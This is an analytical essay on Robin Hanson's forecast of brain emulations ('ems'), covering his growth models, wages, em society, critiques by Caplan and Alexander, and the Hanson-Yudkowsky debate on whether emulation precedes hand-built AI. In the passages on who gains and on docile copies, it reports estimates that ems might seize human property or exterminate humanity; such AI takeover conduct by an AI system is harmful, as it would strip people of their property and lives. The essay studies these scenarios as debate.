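
Hanson's formula for the growth rate has a numerator and a denominator. The numerator adds the growth of general technology, population growth multiplied by the human labour exponent, and the annual fall in computer prices multiplied by the computer exponent. The denominator is 1 minus the exponents for computers and other capital. He chose exponents of 0.25 for labour, 0.5 for other capital and 0.02 for computers, with technology growing 1% a year and population 1.5%. Halving every two years is a continuous fall of about 34.7% a year, so the growth rates are:

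- Before intelligent machines: (0.01 + 0.25 × 0.015 + 0.02 × 0.347) ÷ (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) = 4.3% a year, which doubles output every 16 years.
- After them: (0.01 + 0.27 × 0.347) ÷ (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) = 45% a year, which doubles output every 18 months.

In the second line, labour's exponent of 0.25 has moved to computers, because investors can now add workers as fast as they can buy hardware. The same exponents imply an elasticity of demand for labour of about 2 once investors have adjusted the stock of capital, the same as in the first case of the lawyer example.

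Most of the increase comes from the assumption that computers keep getting cheaper. If their price stopped falling, the second line would give 0.01 ÷ 0.23, or 4.3% a year again. Copying would still raise output while the new workers arrived, but growth would not stay at ten times the old rate. Hanson regarded his figures as conservative because a faster-growing economy would probably also improve its technology faster. When he let technology improve with experience of production, reducing the human labour exponent from 0.25 to 0.241 cut the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months. At 0.24 the model had no steady growth rate. Results this sensitive to the third decimal place are a poor guide to actual numbers, and Hanson based his main conclusions on the less dramatic version.

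He also checked what happens if automation proceeds job by job instead of all at once, with computers first taking over the jobs where people's advantage over them is smallest. In one example, that advantage is three times as large in the job at the 75th percentile as in the job at the 25th. If computer prices halve every two years and output per person grows by 22% a year, computers go from doing a quarter of jobs to three quarters in four years.

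Nothing in these equations is specific to brains, so the argument also applies to hand-built AI, provided it can replace workers as completely as an em could. *AGI Scenarios*, a later economic model of AI, similarly finds that wages stay high until automation passes a threshold, then drop sharply even though people still do some tasks that machines don't. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* argues that technical progress might hold wages up for a time, but that scarce land and energy would probably push them below subsistence in the long run.

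In some models, wages need not fall. *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, an online essay, points out that wages equal output times labour's share, and that automation raises output but reduces labour's share. If workers' share fell from 60% to 6% but output rose twentyfold, their total pay would double. For this to happen in Hanson's scenario, ems would have to stay expensive or people would need work that ems could not do, because employers would not pay a human more than the cost of renting an equally good em.

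Hanson allowed for work of the second kind, since some customers might want a human waiter or musician for status. If such jobs kept the human exponent at 0.05, output would double every 27 months instead of every 18, and human wages would grow along with it. By his formula, wages would first drop to a fifth of their former level for a given output, but growth would make up the loss in five or six years. This much better result for human workers depends on people spending a steady share of a fast-growing income on human service.

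### Growth modes and the economy that doubles in weeks

Hanson based his forecast of even faster growth on economic history. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) divides the past two million years into growth modes, long periods in which the world economy doubles at a roughly steady rate. Hanson used the economic historian Brad DeLong's estimates of world output, but replaced the oldest figures with newer estimates of population. Population can stand in for output because output per person hardly changed for most of history.

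| Growth mode | Doubling time in the model Hanson preferred | Doubling time in the 2008 article |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | About 250,000 years |
| Farming | 909 years | About 900 years |
| Industry | 6.3 years | About 15 years |

The two figures for industry differ because the industrial revolution is unfinished in the preferred model. In that model, the late twentieth-century economy was part way through a slow change from farming's growth rate to a doubling every 6.3 years. The 15-year figure is closer to what economists had measured.

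Farming grew about 250 times as fast as foraging, and industry 60 to 150 times as fast as farming, depending on the figure used. Hanson asked how quickly the economy would double if another such shift sped up growth by a similar factor. His preferred model gave a doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. The 2008 article gives a week to a month, which fits a starting doubling time of 6.3 years better than the 15 years it mentions, since dividing 15 years by 250 and by 60 gives about three weeks and three months.

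The change could also come quickly. According to the 2008 article, if it resembled the industrial revolution, the economy would be doubling every year within three years of the first noticeable departure from normal, and might grow a millionfold in the two years after that.

Hanson estimated when the next growth mode would begin by counting how many times the economy doubled in each mode. It doubled about nine times under foraging, seven under farming and ten under industry by 2008, so by that measure a new mode was already overdue. He also treated the growth of animal brains before humans as an earlier mode, which lasted for sixteen doublings. If the industrial mode also lasts for sixteen, it will end around 2075.

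These calculations don't show what would cause the next mode. Hanson argued that the cause must affect the whole economy, because mining, transport and manufacturing are each too small a part of it. In rich countries about two thirds of income goes directly to wages, so cheap substitutes for workers are a natural candidate. The historical pattern therefore supports the em forecast only if we already have a reason to expect ems.

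The inference assumes that a faster mode of growth is possible within physical limits and that the next speed-up will resemble earlier ones. There have been only two changes of mode among humans, or three if the growth of animal brains counts, which is too few to show how much such changes usually vary. The early data are also thin. Hanson's figures for the whole period before 10,000 BC came from two population estimates, and in a blog post, *Testing My Growth Model*, he conceded that the data on foraging and early farming were "pretty poor".

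The forecast depends even more on the choice of model than on the data. Hanson also tried adding four growth curves, with an extra one between farming and industry. This fitted history almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% against 1.7%, but gave a next doubling time of anything from two and a half weeks to four years. When he gave each model only the data up to 1900, the four-curve model predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000 and his preferred one 22-fold, while the true figure was 37-fold. His published estimates changed accordingly. *Long-Run Growth Trends*, an e-mail he sent to a discussion list in June 1998, gave a range of one month to four years. In the abstract of a later version of the growth paper, he wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" a doubling time measured in days.

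The same history can also be read as gradual acceleration without separate modes. *Hyperbolic growth*, a blog post that also uses DeLong's estimates, lists how long each doubling of output has taken since the year 0. The first took 1,000 years, and the next ones took 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15. The list shows no obvious jump between farming and industry. Hanson had tested a curve of continuous acceleration over two million years. It fit much worse than his model of separate modes, with an average error of 10%, and implied infinite output in 2004. But his own model shows a gradual industrial revolution, so the farming revolution is his only clear example of a sudden change. The post also reports that the last full doubling took 20 years, up from 15, and that the current one had already lasted longer than 20. This slowdown counts against both continuous acceleration and an economy on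 its way to doubling every 6.3 years.

*The Age of Em* uses a doubling time of one month for the economy, which would make it about 4,000 times larger after a year. Hanson supported this partly with his historical pattern and partly with a calculation about manufacturing. Some 3D printers could make half of their own parts in about three days. If the other half took ten times as long, a printer could reproduce itself in five weeks.

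Bryan Caplan, a fellow economist, called the monthly doubling the book's "single craziest claim" in a review for Econlib (2016). He argued that hundreds of bottlenecks would slow such an economy, including zoning laws, scarce natural resources and any essential task that ems did badly. He would be amazed if ems even doubled the present growth rate. Caplan also thought the claim started out so improbable that two weak arguments could not rescue it. Hanson had answered this kind of doubt in 1998 by saying that forecasts of farming or industry would have seemed just as fantastic beforehand. This is a fair reply to people who simply refuse to believe in faster growth, but it doesn't address the bottlenecks. The 2001 model doesn't address them either, since it assumes that investors can produce every kind of capital instantly. Even with that assumption, its main estimate was a doubling time of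 18 months.

### Who gains and who loses

Most people's wealth is mainly their ability to earn. Ems would destroy much of the value of that ability while raising the value of nearly everything else. In the 2008 article, Hanson expected the wealth of people who own real estate, or businesses that build, maintain or supply machines, to grow about as fast as the economy. He expected interest rates to be about as high as that growth rate.

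If the human lawyer from the earlier example works 2,000 hours a year, her annual pay falls from $100,000 to $10,000. At a return of 5% a year, she would need $1.8 million in savings to replace the lost $90,000. If returns rose to 45%, the growth rate in the 2001 model, $200,000 would be enough. In his 2012 talk, Hanson said that people whose investments doubled along with the economy would need only a very small initial amount to live on them comfortably. But someone with no savings gains nothing from a high return.

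This is why Hanson advised his readers in 1994 to diversify. He suggested that they buy mutual funds and real estate, and perhaps trade part of their future wages for other assets. Those who couldn't diversify, he said, should save more. He acknowledged that tax laws encouraged people to put too much of their money into a house, and that many would ignore his advice and later ask politicians to cover their losses. In the 2006 debate he said the people who would end up poor were those who had not insured themselves against the change. People would have to buy that insurance early, from an insurer that owned assets likely to gain from ems, and those who live from payday to payday have little to spend on it.

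Hughes doubted that most people would ever own enough shares to be safe. He wanted a basic income for everyone and strong regulation to slow the change. Hanson had written in 1994 that if politicians had to act, they should tax ems and compensate the losers instead of banning copying. He pointed out to Hughes that it is hard to say who the poor would be. Each em would have far less money than a human but would need far less to live on, and a clan of very poor copies might be rich as a group. A tax on ems to support humans would take from people with low incomes and give to people with higher ones.

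In a conversation that Caplan reported on Econlib, he and Hanson agreed that wages for humans and machines would fall to the machines' subsistence level, but that humans would go on consuming far more than that. In his review, Caplan objected to Hanson's description of such humans as marginalised, arguing that they would be extremely wealthy and own the companies that ems worked for.

Human income would then depend on ems respecting human property. Hanson compared humans to today's retirees, whom nobody robs on a large scale, partly because doing so would threaten the legal and financial systems that everyone relies on. Caplan replied that fast ems would live through thousands of years in one human year. If each generation had a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, and a hundred generations passed in a year, the chance of a seizure that year would be about 40%. He did not expect one, because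 he thought investors would choose docile people to copy.

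## The society described in The Age of Em

*The Age of Em* starts from subsistence wages and an economy that doubles every month, but most of the book describes the ems' lives: whose brains companies would copy, how fast the copies would think, where they would live and what they would do in old age. Hanson derived these forecasts from a few assumptions about emulation and from standard findings in other fields. In long reviews of the book, Bryan Caplan and Scott Alexander doubted that minds in such an economy would stay as human as he described.

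### Assumptions and odds

Hanson assumes that ems are cheap to make, that anyone with spare hardware can copy them, and that nobody can usefully redesign them. As he told Fitch, their owners can turn them on or off, copy or erase them, and run them fast or slow, but can tweak them only in limited ways. He then asks what widely accepted results in physics, computer science and the social sciences imply for such a world. He describes the settled period after the transition because an equilibrium is easier to analyse than the change that leads to it.

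Where standard results leave a detail open, Hanson picks either the most likely value or one simple enough to allow further analysis. He assumes competitive markets with little regulation partly for simplicity, and compares this to looking for lost keys under the lamppost. When nobody knows why people do something, he assumes ems will keep doing it. For example, he expects ems to swear because people swear today.

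Hanson tried to avoid long chains of uncertain steps, which are rarely right. He told Fitch that he almost never combined several speculative details to reach a further conclusion, so readers can reject one detail and keep most of the others. The exception is his assumptions about emulation, because the whole book depends on them.

Hanson put the odds of complete accuracy below one in a thousand, and he also estimated how useful the book might be. Scott Alexander quotes the figures in *Book Review*, a long and mostly admiring essay from 2016. Hanson expected his analysis to usefully inform at least 30% of future situations if the key assumptions hold, and at least 10% allowing for the chance that they fail. If we treat both minimums as estimates and suppose that the analysis is useless when the assumptions fail, the assumptions have a one in three chance of holding (0.10 ÷ 0.30). That is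 lower than his word "likely" suggests, although the assumptions cover more than emulation arriving first.

Hanson cited a 1900 article, in which the engineer John Watkins described life a century later, as evidence that long-range forecasting can work. Alexander counted 28 predictions in it and judged only eight to be at least somewhat correct. Watkins correctly predicted cameras that could send pictures across the world, but he also predicted strawberries as large as apples and an English language without the letters C, X and Q. Most of Hanson's other examples were forecasts of simple quantities, such as population, 10 to 30 years ahead.

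Alexander noticed that Hanson often assumes competition will push ems towards the most efficient institutions. Watkins used the same reasoning when he wrongly predicted that the alphabet would lose three letters. Hanson's forecast that ems would use prediction markets (markets in which people bet on what will happen) to guide decisions deserves less trust than his forecasts about heat or signal delay, because it rests on this assumption and because he had spent decades promoting such markets.

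### A few people copied many times

Employers who could copy the best worker in a trade would have little reason to hire anyone else. Hanson therefore expected about 1,000 clans to earn most wages, and he told Klein that most ems would be copies of "the best few hundred humans". By today's standards, a typical em would be as exceptional as an Olympic gold medallist or a head of state.

Members of a clan would share a personality and many years of memories, so Hanson expected them to trust one another more than identical twins do. Each clan would borrow money, accept legal liability and bargain over wages as a unit. Copying would undermine the rule of one vote per em, because a clan could win an election by making more copies of its members. Hanson thought cities might instead weight votes by each em's speed, which would tie voting power to hardware but require intrusive monitoring.

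Hanson expected ems to be smart, conscientious, calm, married and religious, because these traits are associated with productivity among workers today. That inference seems weak, because a pattern across millions of ordinary workers may not hold among a few hundred extraordinary ones. An employer who can test a copy directly also doesn't need to use its religion to predict its productivity.

Hanson also had a historical reason to expect ems to be more religious. He thinks farming societies used religion and conformity to make people accept hard lives, and that these pressures weakened as industry made people rich enough to resist them. Ems would be poor again, so he expected the older values to return. Caplan objected that income has almost no correlation with conservatism, since rich people tend to be more liberal on social questions but more conservative on economic ones. In *Caplan on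 Age of Em*, Hanson replied that he had explained which kind of conservatism he meant and had cited studies comparing the culture and wealth of nations.

Low wages and strong competition would also mean long hours, perhaps 12 per subjective day (a day as the em experiences it). Men in the United States, France and Germany worked similarly long hours from about 1820 to 1850, averaging 68 to 75 a week. But ems would spend their time off in luxurious virtual surroundings, and would never need to be hungry or ill.

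An em who works 12 hours a day must also pay for hardware during the other 12. Hanson expected ems to save much of this cost by making "spurs", copies that start at the beginning of a working day and end or retire by its close. A spur begins rested and needs no sleep or leisure, which cuts costs by a factor of two or three, but nobody keeps what the spur has learned. In Alexander's example, a surgeon gets one good night's sleep, and her employer then starts a new copy of the rested surgeon whenever the current one tires.

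Hanson expected spurs to do most em work, often in tasks of about an hour. He based this on fatigue research showing that people lose about 0.1% of their mental performance per minute of work and recover about 1% per minute of rest, so they work best with a break every hour or two. Spurs would also let ems check secrets without revealing them. Two ems could each put a spur into a sealed computer, where one spur would tell the other the secret. The computer would then release only a yes or no to show whether the listener was convinced.

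This arrangement works only if ems are willing to end. Hanson expected them to think of a spur's end as forgetting part of a day, not as dying. Reason's reviewer thought the arrangement could cause serious conflict, because every spur would be a fully aware mind, but added that a spur with only a few hours of computing time could do little to rebel. Clans that accepted short lives would also undercut clans that refused. If every clan refused, labour would cost two or three times as much, but the forecasts about clans and cities would still hold.

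### Speed, cities and old age

Brains do much of their work in parallel, so adding processors can make an em run faster. Hanson estimated that the cost of running an em would be roughly proportional to its speed, from a millionth of human speed to a million times human speed. He expected ems to typically run at 1,000 times human speed. The distances in the table are scaled from his figure of 15 kilometres for an em at that speed.

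| Speed relative to a human | Experience in one ordinary day | Relative running cost | Greatest distance for a natural meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000 | 86 seconds | 1/1,000 | 15 million km |
| 1 | 1 day | 1 | 15,000 km |
| 1,000 | 2.7 years | 1,000 | 15 km |
| 1,000,000 | 2,700 years | 1,000,000 | 15 metres |

The limit comes from the speed of light. People take roughly a tenth of a second to react, so an em running 1,000 times faster takes a ten-thousandth of a second. Light travels 30 kilometres in that time, enough to reach another em 15 kilometres away and return. Two such ems further apart would notice a lag in each other's replies.

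Fast ems who work together would therefore need to live close together. They could meet in virtual reality without travelling, so traffic would no longer limit the size of cities, and Hanson expected most ems to crowd into a few huge ones. Their computers would produce so much heat that he estimated cooling pipes would fill about half of a city's volume, perhaps carrying icy slurry in and nearly boiling water out. Cold coasts would suit such cities, and he suggested Norway for the first. Ems would seldom travel between cities, since a one-hour flight would feel like more than 40 days to a typical em.

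Speed would also affect status. Hanson expected managers to run faster than other workers so they could coordinate more people. A faster em would have more time to prepare for any argument and would cost more to run. Ems would need to run at similar speeds to work together, so he expected speeds to cluster, with each cluster about eight times as fast as the one below. The clusters would become social classes with separate cultures. Musical styles in a fast city, for example, might change before slower ems elsewhere could try them.

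Hanson thought minds would grow less flexible with experience, so an em could compete with younger ones for perhaps a subjective century or a few centuries. After that, it could retire cheaply by slowing down. Alexander gave the example of an em with $10 in savings that would need $100 a year to run at human speed. At a thousandth of that speed, it would need only ten cents a year, which its savings would earn at 1% interest. A slow retiree would still be vulnerable to events in the outside world. If em civilisation collapsed after two years, the retiree would have experienced less than 18 hours of retirement.

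Hanson expected the whole era to last only a year or two of ordinary time, which would feel like a thousand years or more to a typical em. This fits his economic history, in which earlier growth modes lasted for 7 to 16 doublings of the economy, since that many would take 7 to 16 months at one doubling a month. But if the economy doubled every 18 months, as in his 2001 model, 16 doublings would take 24 years. Caplan replied to Hanson that a one-in-a-million chance of monthly doubling was generous even if ems arrived.

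### Docile copies and slavery

Caplan agreed with Hanson that companies would copy only a few people but disagreed about which ones. He expected companies to choose humble workaholics who had little personal life and served their employers without complaint. In *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, Caplan called it silly to discuss the love lives and religion of such ems.

In a later post, Caplan explained why he expected most ems to be slaves. He argued that most people would not regard ems as human, so the law would not either. The humans who made the first ems would choose which brains to copy and what conditions the copies woke up in, so they could own them. In the past, slaveholders often didn't know how much each slave could do, so punishing everyone who missed a high target would have damaged much of their workforce. But an em's owner could run a few dozen copies under threat of death, see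 what they achieved, and then demand as much from every other copy on pain of torture. Ems chosen for docility would be unlikely to rebel.

Caplan's post was a reply to Hanson's review of research, *The Future of Slavery*, which argued that owning workers does not make threats the best way to manage them. Slaveholders used close control and pain for work such as picking cotton or rowing galleys. In more complex jobs, they often let slaves make decisions and keep some of their earnings, because motivation mattered more. Hanson expected most em jobs to be complex. He also thought low em wages would leave owners little extra profit to take.

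After Caplan's post, Hanson also argued in *Caplan Debate Status* that the first scans would destroy the brains they copied. The people scanned would therefore either have expected their copies to be treated well or have been killed against their will. This makes slavery less likely at the start, but that expectation would not bind later owners of the copies.

Some of Hanson's historical evidence on slavery is poor. He wrote that slaves were usually a minority even where slavery was common, and put them at about 10% of the population in both the Roman Empire and the American South. The economist Bradley Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, objected that some of Hanson's statements were wrong. The figure for the South is far too low, since the 1860 census counted about a third of the people in the slave states as slaves. Past percentages are a limited guide to ems anyway because, as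 Hanson acknowledged, if the law allowed slavery, copies of one enslaved em could fill every job in which slavery was profitable.

Caplan's main example was the Soviet nuclear programme, whose scientists worked in fear of execution and built a bomb quickly. That is one case, and nobody knows how well they would have worked without the threat. Hanson found no research showing that docile or tortured workers did best in modern jobs, and he found that docility is mainly associated with neuroticism, which tends to reduce productivity. Caplan objected that research on motivation mostly concerns workers who can quit. No past workforce has combined skilled jobs, no right to leave and such accurate knowledge of what each worker could do, so the evidence doesn't settle the question.

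Caplan (2016) estimated that if he was right about docility and slavery, at least 90% of the book's details were wrong. Hanson challenged him to check five random pages. Caplan did, and lowered his estimate to 80% in a post on Econlib. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson went through the 23 passages that Caplan had quoted and set aside four that Caplan had misread, could not judge or disputed only over a word. Caplan had rejected 12 of the other 19, or 63%. Six of those rejections depended on ems being like robots, and without that premise he would have rejected just under a third of the 19.

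If Caplan is right, ems would not form clans, because they would belong to their owners' teams. They would own nothing, so they could not save for retirement. Hanson's forecasts about em politics, friendships and personal identity would mostly fail too. His forecasts that depend on cooling needs or signal speed would still hold, because enslaving ems would not change either. Caplan also agreed that the most productive teams would spread by copying and that few humans could earn wages competing with ems. The audit is too small to give a reliable percentage for the whole book, and its pages came from only three of the book's six parts, excluding the one on physics.

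Caplan did not expect ems to turn on people, again because he thought they would be docile. After he and Hanson debated at the Soho Forum in October 2016, Caplan (2016) reported that Hanson saw a 30% chance of ems exterminating humanity within a year of their creation. Hanson replied in the comments that he had meant at most 30%.

### Altered minds and better machines

Alexander worried more about what would happen to ems after the scan. Stimulants can already sharpen attention, and some antidepressants reduce sexual desire, but these drugs can have unwanted effects on the rest of the body. An em has no biological body, and technicians could apply a simulated drug to one small region of its brain, test the change on thousands of copies and restore any that went wrong. Alexander expected employers to keep ems on stimulants permanently and perhaps to control the parts of their brains that produce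 pleasure, so that ems might never want to think about anything except the current task.

In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson replied that thoughtless workers would not be the most productive. Breaks improve the work of even well-motivated people, wandering minds find hidden problems, and workers who look after their relationships often do better than those who only finish tasks. These habits evolved because they were useful, so he expected employers to adapt them instead of removing them.

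This is a good reason to doubt that the best worker would be mindless, but it doesn't show that ems would stay much as they were. A habit that helps a manager over a whole career may not help a spur with one task and an hour to live. A commenter on Hanson's reply added that copying makes even small improvements very valuable, because an em that did the same work with 10% less processing power could take over an industry. Hanson allowed for about 1,000 useful tweaks. He and his critics disagree about how far such tweaks could change a mind that nobody understands well.

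Heavily modifying ems would undo many of the forecasts that docility would, including those about leisure, romance and religion. It would also weaken Hanson's method, because he predicts ems' behavior from evidence about ordinary people. Copying would still lower wages, and fast ems would still need dense cities.

Alexander also expected AI to arrive before ems. He accused Hanson of a double standard for rejecting large surveys of AI researchers while estimating when emulation would arrive without asking any neuroscientists. Hanson had argued that more funding would not speed up AI research very much, but Alexander found that the study Hanson cited was about government spending on crop research. Alexander added that engineers have usually built useful machines without copying biology. Cars don't have artificial muscles, and the Wright brothers' first plane did not flap its wings.

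In his reply, Hanson called the likelihood of the scenario an auxiliary topic on which he claimed less expertise, and he didn't defend his dates. When the writer Calum Chace called his expectations of AI dogmatic, Hanson answered in *Chace on Age of Em* that expecting emulations first was no more dogmatic than expecting AI first.

If hand-built AI could already do most jobs by the time ems arrived, companies would have little reason to pay for ems. The society in the book would probably never exist, though Hanson's conditional claims about it might still be correct. If AI instead overtook ems a year or two after they arrived, the era would just end about when he expected.

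### Whether ems would be conscious

In a talk about the book, Hanson said that people had long argued about whether an emulation would be conscious, or would be the same person as the original. He set these questions aside to ask what would happen. Caplan thought Hanson had tacitly assumed the answers. Hanson calls ems our descendants and, by Caplan's estimate, gives biological humans about 2% of the book, whereas an agnostic would have given them half.

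Hanson replied that he used ordinary words for people because the book would otherwise be unreadable, and that very little would happen to humans in so short an era. Caplan found the second claim bizarre, since humans would become fabulously rich almost overnight. He wanted to know how happy they would be, how many children they would have and what would become of their politics and religion. These gaps in the book don't show that its forecasts about ems are wrong.

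Those forecasts are almost all about behaviour, and an em by definition behaves as its original would. An unconscious em would still bargain over its wages and claim to be conscious if asked. So none of the forecasts would fail just because ems felt nothing, but whether ems are conscious does affect how good or bad their world would be. Caplan doubted that simulations would be conscious and wrote that, if they were not, torturing one would cause no more pain than shredding paper. On that view, a world of enslaved ems and rich humans would be a great outcome.

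Tom West, commenting on Caplan's review, thought that anyone able to emulate a whole brain would know enough to remove its self-awareness and keep its intelligence. Hanson answered that nobody knows of a part responsible for self-awareness that one could remove without breaking the rest. His answer depends on his assumption that people could copy brains long before they understood them.

People's beliefs about em consciousness could affect the forecasts even if the truth did not. In *My Caplan Turing Test*, Hanson (2016) tried to restate Caplan's position and traced it to the idea that people with no more sympathy for ems than for other mammals would treat them as harshly. Legislators who thought ems felt nothing would have less reason to protect them, which would make slavery more likely. Fewer people would volunteer for a scan that destroyed their brains if they thought the resulting em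 would feel nothing, although a few hundred capable volunteers could supply most of the workforce.

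## Why writers at MIRI and FHI expected AI first

Yudkowsky and many others at MIRI and FHI doubted that emulation would arrive before hand-built AI, mainly because they thought designing a mind was easier than Hanson did. They didn't regard emulation as especially distant. According to Katja Grace's summary of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom thought the necessary technologies could arrive very roughly by the middle of this century, earlier than Hanson's "next century or so".

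### The comparison with flight

In *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, one of his posts from the 2008 debate, now on LessWrong, Yudkowsky recounted a conversation with a man who hoped to build AI by duplicating a brain neuron by neuron. The man reasoned that humans are the only known intelligent systems. Yudkowsky answered that it is hard to build a flying machine if all you know about flight is that birds somehow do it, but an engineer who understands lift can see how something might fly without being much like a bird. He thought an AI would likewise have to do the work that neural circuits do, but would not need anything resembling neurons.

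The post lists five ways in which people hoped to get AI without understanding intelligence:

- buying as much computing power as a brain has and running the best neural networks on it
- waiting for the Internet to become complex enough to think
- programming a computer with a huge number of common-sense facts
- scanning a brain and duplicating its parts
- rerunning natural selection on a computer

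Yudkowsky conceded that the last two would work eventually, although evolving an AI might take a computer the size of the Moon. He compared researchers who work without a theory to alchemists, who struggled without realising they lacked chemistry. He expected AI to become much easier once somebody had the right insights.

The history of flight shows that engineers can match nature without copying it, but not how long they will take to find the principle they need. One online commenter at the time was more than 90% confident that engineered AI would come first, because engineers nearly always design things instead of scanning them. Another replied that an abacus is easier to build than Stonehenge but did not come first, since people have to understand what to build before the ease of building it matters. A further objection was that birds are only one solution to flight, whereas much of what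 people want from an intelligent machine is knowledge about human life. A robot butler, for example, has to know what words mean in particular social situations.

In their 2008 and 2011 debates, Hanson and Yudkowsky mostly discussed questions that bear only indirectly on which technology would come first. When Hanson posted his em scenario, he told commenters that it assumed emulation without other kinds of machine intelligence, and he left the likelihood of that to other posts. He later summarised Yudkowsky as expecting a human-level AI "in the next few decades", probably made by a less capable AI that had improved itself. Hanson doubted that people would find the necessary designs soon.

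Hanson expected emulation developers to try many shortcuts and fairly easily find "several orders of magnitude" of savings in computing power. Yudkowsky replied that this was a much stronger claim than saying that a brain could be emulated at all. He compared it to making an emulated bird thousands of times more efficient without learning how birds fly. He thought that anyone who understood the brain's software well enough to do this would know enough to write an AI from scratch. If he was right, emulations might become cheap enough to replace workers only when hand-built AI was already within reach.

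Hanson replied that the first emulation would probably contain far more biological detail than it needed, so developers could save computing power by leaving some out. The Roadmap's figures make this plausible. If developers started with a level 6 model and found by trial and error that level 4 was enough, they would cut computing power by a factor of ten million without a theory of how thought works. Yudkowsky's objection would then apply only to further savings.

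### What evolution shows about the difficulty

Yudkowsky also argued that the brain's design can't be very complicated, because natural selection produced it. In the 2011 transcript on LessWrong, he called evolution a single, simple algorithm that works extremely slowly. If two parents have sixteen children and two survive to reproduce, selection has halved the number three times, which amounts to three bits of information per generation.

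Humans have about 750 megabytes of DNA, and Yudkowsky believed that at least 90% of it was junk. On those figures, no more than 75 megabytes describe the whole body, including the brain. He thought the brain was simpler than Microsoft's Windows Vista operating system, though it used its complexity far better.

He estimated how much remained to be discovered by comparing what an encyclopedia of cognitive science explained with what it left unexplained. He counted the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on probability and causation as one real insight into intelligence, and guessed that about ten more of that size would be enough. He was sure the number was more than one and less than a thousand, and thought it was probably less than a hundred. He acknowledged that these estimates were intuitive.

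A short design can still be hard to find, just as a twenty-character password is short but hard to guess. Even if ten insights is the right number, the date depends on how often they come. Ten would take 50 years at one every five years, but 150 at one every fifteen, and ems could then arrive first even on Hanson's schedule. Hanson made a similar point in 2008, adding that the record of such insights was not encouraging. Yudkowsky replied that whether compact insights exist is a different question from whether anyone will find them soon, and that people should consider the first question before the second. That order is sensible, but a forecast of which technology comes first needs answers to both questions.

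Bostrom drew a weaker conclusion from evolution. In Grace's summary, he says it proves that human-level intelligence is possible but leaves unclear how much effort people would need to produce it. He warned against assuming that intelligence was likely to evolve just because it evolved on Earth. Even if intelligence almost never evolves, the only beings who can ask how likely it was live on planets where it did. Grace noted that people disagree about whether this kind of reasoning is valid.

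Bostrom roughly calculated that rerunning evolution on computers would be too expensive for at least a century, although researchers might find ways to make the process more efficient. A commenter on Grace's post estimated the shortfall, taking Bostrom's figure as 10³⁰ to 10⁴⁰ FLOPS-years. One FLOPS-year is the work a machine does in a year at one calculation per second. The commenter reckoned that a $500 billion project could buy about 10²⁰ FLOPS-years, which is too little by a factor of 10¹⁰ to 10²⁰.

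The same commenter thought that a well-designed search could close much of this gap. Gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, calculates how to adjust all of a network's connections at once instead of trying random mutations. That might save a factor of 10¹⁰. Researchers might also judge a simulated organism in an hour instead of waiting for it to live and reproduce, which could save another factor of 10⁵. The commenter saw a more than 1% chance that a good theory of evolution would make the project practical on 2014 computers.

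Another reader objected that Bostrom's estimate included only the simulated neurons and left out the environment that would test them, which usually takes the most computation. Nobody knew which tests would reward general intelligence over narrow tricks, either. This is a serious gap in the calculation, but the possibility of an efficient search still matters to the dispute, because it would let engineers produce an AI before they had either Yudkowsky's ten insights or a scan of a human brain.

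### Bostrom's two routes

Bostrom's requirements for emulation were much the same as the Roadmap's: scanning, translation of the images into a model, and hardware to run it. He thought steady, incremental progress could supply all three. For example, some microscopes can already show individual atoms, which is much finer detail than emulation requires, but they are far too slow to image a whole brain. He also mentioned the worm *C. elegans*, whose neural connections researchers had already mapped.

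He expected human-level AI to need the ability to learn, handle uncertainty, and form concepts. It might begin as a "seed AI", a modest program that improves its own design and then improves the result. He thought people might therefore see only modest AI for a long time and then be surprised by something much more capable.

How much warning people would get before emulation depends on which of the three technologies matures last. If everyone is waiting for cheaper computers, they can follow the price. Nobody can measure progress towards an unknown insight that way, so the date of hand-built AI is harder to estimate. AI could arrive much earlier or much later than emulation, which is a reason to be less confident in Hanson's order but does not establish the opposite one.

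Grace also reported a survey in which Bostrom and his colleague Vincent Müller asked which research approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence, allowing more than one answer. Among participants at conferences on artificial general intelligence, 46% chose whole brain emulation, but none of the respondents from a list of the 100 most cited AI authors did. The groups gave very similar answers about the other approaches.

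The result from the most cited authors is the clearest sign that established AI researchers didn't share Hanson's forecast. It is limited evidence, because AI researchers are not experts on brain scanning and the question was about which approaches would contribute, not which would succeed first. The conference participants were presumably more interested in human-level AI than most researchers, and nearly half of them took emulation seriously.

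### Architecture and content

Towards the end of the 2008 debate on LessWrong, Hanson suspected that he and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about how powerful architecture is in AI and how quickly people could discover better architectures. He defined a system's content as its small, modular features, and its architecture as its most important and least modular ones. In a mind, content includes facts, skills, habits and strategies, and architecture is the overall organisation that lets the mind acquire and use them.

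A copied brain comes with both architecture and content. AI designers would have to supply the content, and how much work that takes depends largely on how well their architecture learns. Yudkowsky thought intelligence was mostly architecture, and that architecture was mostly a matter of deep insights. Hanson thought architecture made some difference, but that an AI would never work without an enormous amount of content.

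Yudkowsky argued that people underrate mental architecture because everyone they deal with has almost the same one. If a complicated part of the brain required ten genes, and half the population carried each gene, only about one person in a thousand (0.5¹⁰) would have all ten. A mechanism that worked so rarely could not spread, so evolution has to build complex machinery one piece at a time, with each piece becoming common before the next can depend on it. Healthy people therefore have the same mental machinery, and the differences they notice in one another are mostly differences in knowledge.

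Yudkowsky said one has to look at chimpanzees to see what happens when the architecture varies. Their ancestors separated from ours about five million years ago, and they have nearly all the same brain areas as we do. The human brain is only about three times as large as one would expect in a primate of our size. Chimpanzees know some things that most people don't, such as how to use a branch to collect ants. But they contribute nothing to science, and Yudkowsky concluded that a fairly small change in architecture had made an enormous difference.

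Hanson replied that a single change, the ability to pass on culture through language, could explain this, because it let humans become powerful by accumulating knowledge over many generations. He thought the rest of humanity would easily outcompete a group of people with slightly better brains who had to start again alone in a forest. He also suggested that chimpanzees might be able to do many human jobs if they were willing to take instructions.

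Yudkowsky answered with the case of Kanzi, an ape who grew up among researchers and learned a great deal by watching them teach his mother. Kanzi had human teachers and access to human culture, but he didn't become a scientist. This is a good reply to the suggestion that apes lack only obedience, but it is less effective against Hanson's main point, that one important change in architecture does not mean many more remain to be found.

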